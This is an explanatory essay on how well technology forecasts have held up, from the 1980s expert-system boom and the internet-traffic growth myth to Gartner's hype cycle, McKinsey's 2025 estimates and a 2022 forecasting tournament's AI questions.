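In the early 1980s, most AI companies wrote human knowledge into their programs by hand. These programs, called expert systems, set off the first large commercial boom in AI, which began to collapse in 1987. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies correctly believed that internet traffic was growing exponentially, but many of them greatly overestimated the rate.

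### Turning experts' knowledge into rules

An expert system consisted of if-then rules and an inference engine, a program that applied them to the facts of a case. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, the engineer then ran test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules, and asked the specialist what to change.

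Mycin, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, helped doctors choose antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) quotes one of Mycin's rules for meningitis. If a patient with serious burns had an infection that might be bacterial, but the stained sample showed no organisms, the rule suggested a particular bacterium as a possible cause. Mycin's recommendations were about as accurate as a doctor's.

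Expert systems appealed to companies because human experts are scarce and expensive. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Governments also spent heavily. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation Project, a national programme to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had led the work on Mycin, warned that Japan could overtake the United States in computing. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to raise the yearly budget for one of the agency's main AI programmes from $14 million to $44 million (Roland, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Two start-ups that Feigenbaum had co-founded,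 Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, won contracts to build general-purpose tools for expert systems.

DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied at most 100 a second. DARPA assumed that a lack of computing power was holding expert systems back.

### Market forecasts for 1990

*Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990*, published in 1985 by the market research firm INPUT, forecast that customers' spending on AI software and services would rise from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. Spending would grow 50% a year, doubling about every 20 months. INPUT expected cheaper computers, military funding and competition from Japan to drive this growth.

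The firm also saw serious obstacles. Customers were confused about what AI was, and there were too few knowledge engineers. Some packages cost $80,000 for the software and another $30,000 for a workstation that only one person could use.

Other forecasts from the time were much bolder. The table compares four of them with the closest available outcomes. The forecasts from 1986 and the outcome for 1990 come from Phillips, and the outcomes for 1993 come from the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

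| Market | Forecaster or publication | Forecast for 1990 | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software and services | INPUT, 1985 | $885 million | Just over $200 million in 1993 (North American vendors) |
| Expert systems | Business Week, 1986 | $800 million | About $150 million in 1993 (North American vendors) |
| All AI | Financial World, 1986 | $2 billion | About $400 million in 1990 |
| All AI | Arthur D. Little, 1986 | $12 billion | About $400 million in 1990 |

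These comparisons are rough. Phillips warns that even reputable magazines gave very different figures for the same year, and the vendors' sales leave out systems that companies built for themselves. But the two forecasts for the whole AI market were too high by factors of about 5 and 30, and differences in definition can't easily explain gaps that large.

INPUT's forecast for expert systems implied growth of 61% a year from 1985, when sales were $74 million. On these figures, a no-change forecast would have been more accurate. INPUT's list of obstacles was more useful than the growth rate it forecast.

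### The collapse of the AI industry

The hardware companies failed first. Developers wrote most early commercial expert systems in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers, and many ran them on Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed for that language. According to Phillips, the market for these machines was $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics, the leading maker, had a 58% share.

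A smaller competitor, Lisp Machines Inc., filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year, according to a trade article that Horton (1988) reposted on an online forum. Texas Instruments stopped selling its Lisp machines in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

Ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp. The best Lisp machines still outperformed them in 1988, but cost more than $50,000 each. INPUT had counted cheaper computing as a reason for AI to grow, and computing did become cheaper. This helped people who wanted to run AI programs, but it destroyed the business of selling Lisp machines. An investor who was right about Moore's law could therefore still have lost everything on Symbolics, which made those machines.

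Software companies had other problems. Many customers could not connect programs written in Lisp to their existing databases, and Phillips concludes that customers used very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s. Palladian, a start-up that raised more than $20 million, sold a financial adviser program for $95,000 and closed in 1989. Even successful systems needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, more than most other companies could afford.

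*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a warning about today's much larger AI boom, describes two further weaknesses of expert systems. They became unreliable when a case fell at or beyond the edge of their knowledge, and they often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even an accurate diagnostic program saved doctors little time. Faster computers would not have solved either problem.

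In the 1988 article, the director of the AI programme at Arthur D. Little, the consultancy behind the $12 billion forecast, said AI was "clearly not the broadly based technology people thought it was". DARPA had abandoned its main self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing research towards high-speed numerical calculation. Phillips writes that DARPA's cuts in the late 1980s hurt AI companies badly because many depended on government customers.

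Research funding continued, however. According to the Commerce Department's assessment, American spending on AI research was just over $200 million a year from 1990. The federal government paid for about three-quarters of it, but shrinking defence budgets were pushing researchers towards short-term projects.

### A warning from 1984

Some AI researchers had seen the danger. At a 1984 conference panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case for five years later, which some people were already calling the "AI Winter". In that scenario, self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's project would go nowhere, every start-up would close, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would be unable to get money for anything connected with AI and would rename their projects. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA, who was choosing the agency's expert-system contractors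 that year, also spoke on the panel, according to the transcript in AI Magazine (1985).

McDermott called this scenario unlikely, but much of it came true by the early 1990s. DARPA's vehicle project ended, Japan's programme missed its main goals, and many researchers called their work "machine learning", "pattern recognition" or something similar. The scenario was too pessimistic about the start-ups. The four best-known expert-system companies all lost money and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, but each still existed in some form in 1999.

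His warning was more accurate than the market forecasts, although he gave no probability beyond "unlikely". He based it on specific things that could go wrong, while the market forecasts assumed rapid growth would continue.

### Did AI become less important?

Sales of Lisp machines collapsed, and investors and the press lost interest. Communications of the ACM describes the AI winter as a two-decade slump and reports that by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language texts less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s.

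The use of AI still spread during at least the first part of that slump. By 1993, according to the Commerce Department's assessment, 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI to some degree, and AI vendors' revenue had more than doubled since 1988. But four large public vendors lost $106 million on total revenue of $473 million from 1988 to 1993. Customers also stopped thinking of some of the technology as AI. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of ordinary database software.

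The boom and its collapse therefore show that AI's importance can fall, at least if importance means investment, hardware sales or public attention. They are weaker evidence against a long-term rise in use. Burrus included AI among his core technologies in *Technotrends* in 1993, and he was right about the following decades. But Symbolics filed for bankruptcy that same year, and a company that bought its machines in 1986 because it expected AI to become important one day would have had little use for them by the time AI became important.

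### Internet traffic "doubles every 100 days"

Senator contrasts expert systems, whose boom ended in disillusionment, with the internet, which eventually met the expectations of the 1990s. Yet many of the companies that built the internet's long-distance networks went bankrupt, partly because of a false claim about how fast traffic was growing.

The claim came from UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that carry traffic between smaller networks. The telecoms company WorldCom acquired UUNET at the end of 1996. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, later looked into the claim. Odlyzko (2010) found that from 1997 to 2001 the UUNET executives John Sidgmore and Mike O'Dell mostly spoke of *capacity* doubling every 100 days, and only on UUNET's own network. Capacity is the amount of data that links can carry, while traffic is the amount they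 do carry. A company expanding quickly can double its capacity long before its customers need it.

People remember this differently. Min (2010) quotes Jessica Yu, a former UUNET employee, who remembered O'Dell giving presentations about *traffic* doubling every 100 days but objected that UUNET's traffic was never the same as the whole internet's.

In April 1998 a US Commerce Department report stated that, by UUNET's estimate, "Internet traffic doubles every 100 days", according to an email from Odlyzko that Mauch (2010) quotes. The report gave official backing to a claim about all internet traffic that had begun as a statement about one company's capacity.

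Other people repeated similar figures for years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* cites Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who wrote in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to each other, said its traffic doubled about every 100 days. The exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

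### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured traffic

Most people could not check the claim. Until 1995, the main American backbone was NSFNET, a government-funded network that published its traffic figures. Private companies then took over, and most kept their figures secret. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted in 2001 that there had been no real data since the changeover.

In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) estimated internet traffic from the capacity of backbone links, evidence of how full the links were, and traffic figures from the networks that still published them. They found that traffic had roughly doubled every year in the early 1990s, grown about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, and returned to doubling about once a year in 1997. Odlyzko's later estimates show about the same rate up to 2000.

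The table gives their estimates of traffic on American backbones in December of each year. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| Year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | |
| 1992 | 4.4 | |
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
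| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Growing 100-fold in two years means doubling about every 110 days, so the claim had been nearly true for a short time. In those two years the web became popular, and large online services such as America Online connected millions of existing subscribers to it. Because these subscribers could only join once, anyone who extrapolated from 1995 and 1996 was treating a one-off jump as a lasting trend.

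Doubling every 100 days means growing by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, each year. After four years, traffic would be about 25,000 times its starting level, compared with 16 times if it doubled once a year. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 1,500.

Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates are uncertain, and Odlyzko used "doubling each year" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. But even if traffic grew 150% a year, the claim would be too high by a factor of about 600 after four years.

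A simple calculation would also have exposed the problem. Roughly 400 million people worldwide were online at the end of 2000. If American backbones alone had carried 37 million terabytes a month, the traffic would have averaged more than 90 gigabytes per person. Most homes still used dial-up modems, which could receive only about 18 gigabytes a month even if they ran day and night.

Some experts thought Odlyzko's figures were too low. Caslon, a website on internet policy, reports that Larry Roberts, who led development of the internet's predecessor, estimated in 2001 that traffic was quadrupling each year and expected this to continue until 2008. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, put growth at 80–100% a year. Even Roberts's estimate was less than a third of the 12.6-fold growth that the 100-day claim implied.

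Odlyzko still called the internet's growth of 100% a year "unprecedented" and thought companies needed new ways of planning for it. The capacity of private data lines, which businesses rented to connect their own offices, was growing by only 15–20% a year.

### The fibre glut and the bankruptcies

In the late 1990s, companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing, Qwest and Level 3 borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. By 2002 they and their competitors were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid in the United States. That figure exaggerates the mistake somewhat, because digging the trench costs much more than the fibre, and it makes sense to add spare strands while the trench is open. But the companies also had far more capacity for sale than customers wanted, and prices collapsed.

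Overestimating growth was especially dangerous for companies that borrowed to build. If traffic doubled once a year, capacity built for one year of growth at the claimed rate would take more than three and a half years to fill, and capacity built for two years would take more than seven. A company that had borrowed would have to pay interest throughout, while newer equipment allowed competitors to offer the same service for less.

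The Canadian company 360networks sought bankruptcy protection in 2001, and Global Crossing followed in January 2002. WorldCom filed in July 2002 with more than $100 billion in assets, the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time.

The 100-day claim was one of several causes. Several companies built along the same routes, each hoping to win much of the same traffic. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. WorldCom's executives committed a huge accounting fraud. Some people in the industry may never have believed the 100-day claim. Odlyzko (2010), in *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, reports that people perceived it in very different ways.

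Burrus treats growth in bandwidth as one of the three accelerators that determine when hard trends arrive. In the 1990s, bandwidth was almost certain to grow, and its growth was exponential. Companies that borrowed on the assumption that traffic would double every 100 days could still go bankrupt, because traffic grew too slowly for them to repay their loans on schedule.

Coffman and Odlyzko also extrapolated an exponential trend, but they used the rate they had measured. In 1998 they forecast that data traffic in the United States would overtake voice traffic around 2002 if current trends continued. Data traffic overtook voice at about that time, as WorldCom and Global Crossing were going bankrupt.

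## Consultancy forecasts: Gartner's hype cycle and McKinsey's estimates for 2025

Both the internet and AI went through a boom and a collapse before they became part of everyday business. Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on technology, publishes yearly charts based on the idea that new technologies typically follow a similar pattern, which it calls the hype cycle. Gartner and other firms also publish forecasts with dates and figures. In 2013 the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey estimated what twelve technologies could be worth in 2025, and some of its estimates can now be checked.

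### The five phases of the hype cycle

Gartner divides the cycle into five phases:

1. **Innovation Trigger:** A breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** The press reports success stories, but there are often many failures too. Some companies act, while many wait.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment:** Experiments disappoint, interest fades, and some suppliers fail.
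4. **Slope of Enlightenment:** Companies learn where the technology helps, and suppliers release improved versions.
5. **Plateau of Productivity:** Mainstream adoption takes off.

Gartner's chart plots its measure of expectations for a technology against time, and the curve has no growth rate or doubling time. Exponential claims are usually about performance, price or use, so the curve and an exponential claim can both be true. After 2000, for example, American internet traffic kept growing quickly while the shares of the companies that carried it collapsed.

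The technology writer David Gerard traces the idea to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. Jackie Fenn of Gartner adapted his graph in 1995. Gerard objects that Fosdick never assumed every technology would recover from its hype, and that Gartner dropped Fosdick's separate line for usefulness.

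This makes the later part of Gartner's curve hard to interpret. In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) describes the curve as a bell-shaped wave of hype combined with an S-curve of maturity. The peak therefore mostly reflects publicity, while the plateau mostly reflects how well the technology works and how many people use it.

Gartner's analysts decide where to place each technology on the chart by looking at stock market activity, media coverage and enquiries from clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, which also reports that a full cycle can take 10 to 30 years. Each technology has a label estimating how long it will take to reach the plateau, such as "two to five years", and these labels are the easiest part of the chart to check.

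### How many technologies complete the cycle?

In an early test, *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it), they compared the hype cycle's results with counts of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model. But three technologies are too few to show how often the curve fails, and seven years is short for a cycle that can last 30.

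Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within other models of how technologies develop.

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." More than 200 technologies appeared on the charts, over 50 of them in only one year. Mullany found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner identified early and that then moved fairly predictably through the whole cycle. Some important technologies never appeared, such as the virtualization software that lets one server do the work of several. The first chart, from 1995,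 showed speech recognition as almost mature, but it took decades longer.

Gartner can rename an entry or merge it with another, so a technology that disappears from the chart may not have failed. Other technologies appear late. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, disappointment and then widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. If the technologies that recover are the same ones that complete the cycle, only about half of breakthrough technologies enter the trough.

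The pattern does fit some famous cases. British investors poured money into railway shares in the nineteenth century and the shares crashed, but the companies used the money they had raised to build lines across the country. The Economist contrasts this with cloud computing, solar power and social media, which spread without a comparable bust, and with carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers, which went bust and have not recovered.

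Mullany had counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that followed the curve. He tracked where Gartner placed them, while The Economist described what happened to them in the market. Because two careful reviewers disagree about such well-known examples, the estimate of a fifth is uncertain too.

Truong also cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most go through all five stages, but this more favourable result is doubtful too. *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020) used six kinds of analysis to rank technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, and a ranking does not show how many technologies completed the cycle. Its top ten included quantum computing and autonomous vehicles, neither of which was in widespread use by 2017.

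In *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a Gartner analyst accepts that a technology sometimes enters the trough and "never comes out". Gartner also has a label for technologies that it expects to become obsolete before they reach the plateau. Allowing for these failures makes the model more realistic but harder to test, because it can accommodate both a technology that recovers and one that disappears. Gerard notes that Bitcoin promoters often use the curve to argue that a slump will end in success. During a slump, however, nobody yet has evidence that the technology will recover.

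### Generative AI on the charts

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technology chart in 2020 and was still climbing in 2021, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Gartner left it out of the 2022 edition, which featured NFTs, digital humans and the metaverse. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Generative AI returned near the peak in 2023 and had passed it by 2024. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025) reports that it was descending into the trough in 2025 on Gartner's separate chart for AI.

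Use of AI rose during this supposed decline. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of organisations regularly using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33% in 2023 to 65% in early 2024 and 79% in mid-2025. The US Census Bureau's estimate of the share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1% when The Economist published its article in August 2024, but it was almost 10% a year later.

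But managers were disappointed with generative AI. 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment* quotes Gartner's 2024 finding that the technology had mostly "yet to deliver its anticipated business value". According to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), the average company spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results.

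Gartner's definition of the trough also includes fading interest and failing suppliers. Neither had happened on a large scale by 2025, and investment kept rising. The hype cycle therefore correctly predicted that many managers would be disappointed, but a company that took the trough to mean its competitors were giving up on generative AI would have been badly wrong.

In 2023 Gartner expected generative AI to reach the plateau in two to five years, or between 2025 and 2028, according to Neowin's *Generative AI has reached the peak of inflated expectations*. Gartner has said that a technology typically enters the plateau when 20–30% of its target audience has adopted or is adopting it. By McKinsey's measure, generative AI had already passed that level in 2023, when Gartner placed it near the peak. By a stricter measure, it may only just be reaching that level, since 22% of organisations in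 a 2026 Gartner survey had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. Whether the forecast was early, late or correct depends on what counts as adoption.

AI agents have since taken over at the peak of the hype cycle, according to Gartner (2025), and *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agentic AI there again. The Economist's figure of six in ten is a reason for caution about any newly fashionable technology, but how many people use agents, and for what, is better evidence of their future.

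### McKinsey's estimates for 2025

In *Disruptive technologies* (2013), the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that twelve technologies could together have a "potential economic impact" of $14–33 trillion a year in 2025. The table lists the four most closely related to AI, with a rough judgement of each.

| Technology | Potential impact in 2025 | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | $5.2–6.7 trillion | Well below the range |
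| Internet of things | $2.7–6.2 trillion | Near the bottom of the range |
| Advanced robotics | $1.7–4.5 trillion | Probably below, but partly impossible to check |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | $0.2–1.9 trillion | Far below the range |

To produce these amounts, McKinsey's researchers chose some likely uses of each technology, made assumptions about how widely people would adopt them, and estimated the resulting benefits rather than forecasting sales or GDP. The benefits include consumer surplus, the value that customers receive beyond the price they pay. If a passenger would pay $15 for a ride that costs $10, the surplus is $5. The researchers did not fully adjust the amounts for the risk that a technology would fail or arrive late, and they warned that the twelve ranges overlap and cannot simply be added up.

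McKinsey described the total as neither predictive nor comprehensive. Strictly speaking, no outcome could prove it wrong, because a potential benefit can go unrealised. But companies and governments use such figures to decide where to invest, so it is fair to ask how much of the potential had been realised by 2025.

McKinsey's estimate for autonomous vehicles is the easiest to check. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, provided about 14 million rides in 2025. If each ride had created $100 of value, the total would have been $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the low end of McKinsey's range. Chinese robotaxi companies add to this total, but not nearly enough to reach that range.

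McKinsey also estimated that the technology could save 30,000 to 150,000 lives a year. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. At the average American rate, one or two people would have died in crashes over that distance, so Waymo could hardly have saved more than that. Partly automated cars are far more common, and automatic braking has probably prevented many deaths. But drivers of these cars generally still have to watch the road, which rules out most of the savings in time that McKinsey included.

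In 2021 McKinsey estimated that the internet of things had created about $1.6 trillion of value in 2020. That value had to grow by 11% a year to reach the low end of the 2025 range, and by 31% a year to reach the high end. The number of connected devices rose from about 12 billion in 2020 to 21 billion in 2025, or about 12% a year. If value grew at the same rate, it reached about $2.8 trillion, just inside the range. This result depends heavily on McKinsey's own figure for 2020, which is hard to verify.

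Robots are harder to judge because $0.8–2.6 trillion of the range came from improving and extending people's lives, for example through robotic surgery and better artificial limbs. The size of that part depends on the dollar value a researcher assigns to an extra year of healthy life. At the low end of the range, the remaining $0.9 trillion or so would have to come from robots in factories and commercial services. Factories used about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024. Even if each saved its owner $100,000 a year, roughly the cost of two factory workers in a rich country, the total would be $470 billion. Commercial service robots would have to contribute about $430 billion more, which seems unlikely.

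The estimate for knowledge work matters most for claims about AI. McKinsey expected that by 2025 software could do the work of 110–140 million full-time employees. The low end of the dollar range equals more than 4% of world output in 2025, and a productivity gain that large would be hard to miss. But in McKinsey's own 2025 survey, only 39% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, which is less than one-fiftieth of McKinsey's low end.

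McKinsey deserves credit for choosing knowledge work in 2013, when its best examples were systems such as IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri. AI models can now do many of the tasks it had in mind, so the estimate looks too early rather than fundamentally mistaken. But the width of McKinsey's ranges was a poor guide to their reliability. The high end was more than nine times the low end for autonomous vehicles but only 1.3 times for knowledge work, and that narrow range suggested much more certainty than McKinsey could have had.

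### Forecasts of AI spending and adoption

Analysts' market forecasts are easier to score than estimates of potential. The market research firm IDC has forecast worldwide AI spending since the 2010s. Gartner has forecast the adoption of generative AI and the share of projects that companies would abandon. The table compares two forecasts from each firm with later figures from IDC, McKinsey's 2025 survey, and a 2025 survey by the financial data company S&P Global.

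| Forecast | Closest outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2016: AI spending of more than $47 billion in 2020 | About $50 billion (IDC) | Very close |
| IDC, 2020: more than $110 billion in 2024 | About $235 billion (IDC) | Less than half the outcome |
| Gartner, 2023: more than 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI by 2026 | 79% of organisations in mid-2025 (McKinsey) | Close |
| Gartner, 2024: companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a trial by the end of 2025 | The average organisation scrapped 46% of its AI trials (S&P Global) | Right, but the minimum was low |

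These forecasts were much more accurate than those for the AI market of the 1980s. IDC's first forecast implied growth of 55% a year from $8 billion in 2016. That growth occurred, whereas INPUT had wrongly expected similar rates three decades earlier.

IDC then expected growth to slow to about 20% a year after 2020. Extending the earlier rate of 55% would have produced a forecast of about $290 billion for 2024, which is 23% too high, while IDC's actual forecast was 53% too low. Trend extrapolation would therefore have been more accurate, though the analysts could not have known that ChatGPT would appear halfway through the period.

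How accurate a forecast looks depends on how the market is defined. In August 2020 IDC estimated that year's AI spending at about $50 billion. It also published a revenue estimate of $156.5 billion, which counted far more of the software and hardware connected with AI. By the broader measure, the 2016 forecast was too low by a factor of more than three. IDC may also have widened its narrower definition between 2020 and 2024, which would make its second forecast look worse than it was.

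Companies' own plans are a less reliable guide to adoption. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 20% of American executives said they would deploy AI throughout their companies in 2019. A year later, only 4% planned to do so in 2020. Some of the others may have already deployed it, but the drop is so large that many probably found it harder than expected. PwC's best-known AI forecast, that the technology could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy, is for 2030, so it can't be checked yet.

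Plans for AI agents now look similar. According to Gartner (2026), only 17% of organisations have deployed them, but more than 60% expect to within two years. But Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. This forecast has a quantity, a threshold and a date, so anyone with good project data will be able to check it.

### A committee that grades itself

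The IEEE Computer Society, the computing branch of an international association of engineers, is one of the few forecasters that review their whole list of predictions every year. Each January, a committee of its members gives about twenty technologies letter grades for criteria such as their chance of technical success, benefit to humanity and market adoption. Later in the year, the committee meets again to compare its predictions with what happened.

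IEEE Computer Society's *Success in the Rear View* (2024) reports that the committee gave itself an "A" for 2024. The predictions for 20 of the 21 technologies "varied by less than one standard deviation". The committee also listed its disappointments: the metaverse made less technical progress and won fewer users than expected, 3D printing fell short, and the ratings for tools to manage misinformation dropped the most. This is more open than Burrus's practice of presenting three successes from a list of 25.

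The "A" is still weak evidence of skill. The committee did not explain in its announcement which standard deviation it used. If it was the spread of the members' opinions, the forecasts were easier to get right when the members disagreed more. If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviation matched their typical size, only about 14 of the 21 results would have fallen within it. The actual count was 20, which suggests that the margin was generous.

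The committee also published its scorecard on 9 October, nine months after the forecasts and before the year was over. Few technologies change much in that time, so a forecast of no change might also have earned an "A". The same members can help make the predictions and judge the results, and letter grades leave them plenty of discretion. Outside graders and published measures, such as headset sales for the metaverse, would make the score more convincing.

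## The 2022 forecasting tournament and later expert panels

Unlike the IEEE committee, which chooses its own technologies and grades its own results, participants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities in answer to questions set by the organisers, who then compare the answers with what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Many of its questions concerned events decades away, but some, including several about AI, could be checked within three years.

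### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists who had proven accurate in earlier tournaments. The others were domain experts who had worked on at least one of the four threats. They debated 59 main questions, or 172 counting every part.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this.

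Organisers can easily reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but they cannot reward anyone for correctly forecasting human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament's organisers therefore also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other people's answers. They also rewarded persuasive arguments. Reciprocal scoring works well if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, but it can also reward people for sharing a mistake.

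Participants could change their answers until 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT 30 days later.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant. If scores follow a normal distribution, someone one standard deviation above the median did better than about 84% of participants. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median, roughly the third percentile. This scale ranks forecasters against each other, so it cannot reveal an error that they all made. To find shared errors, the institute had to compare forecasts on individual questions with simple baselines.

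### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual outcomes were, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

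| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where the worst possible score is 1. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the outcomes were far from independent, because better language models raised scores on all of these tests, so the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

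Astral Codex Ten quotes at length from an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted. These points were reasonable given what happened to expert systems in the 1980s, but they led to bad forecasts. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, so the "experts" on AI may have known little about how the models worked.

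Participants also expected much less investment. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and their later forecasts implied growth of 6–11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34–91%. OpenAI had already spent about $63 million on training GPT-4, according to a leak that Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023. At 11% annual growth from $35 million in 2024, spending would not have reached $63 million until about 2030.

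The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

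The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters' caution about new technology was therefore sensible in general but failed badly on AI.

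### Why simple baselines did so well

Individual participants did not beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued, and others concerned unlikely events, which did not happen.

A no-change forecast has an advantage when the events are unlikely and the sample is small. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. A well-informed forecaster says 3% every time, while the no-change forecast is equivalent to saying 0%. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the no-change forecast gets a perfect score and the forecaster gets a slightly worse one. Only a much longer list of questions would reliably show that 3% was the better answer.

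On the three AI benchmarks, a forecaster who assumed that scores would stay at their 2022 level would have done even worse than the superforecasters, so the result does not mean that a no-change forecast is a good guide to AI. It does suggest that the participants' dozens of hours of research and debate added little on the slow-moving questions, where extending a straight line on a chart would have done as well.

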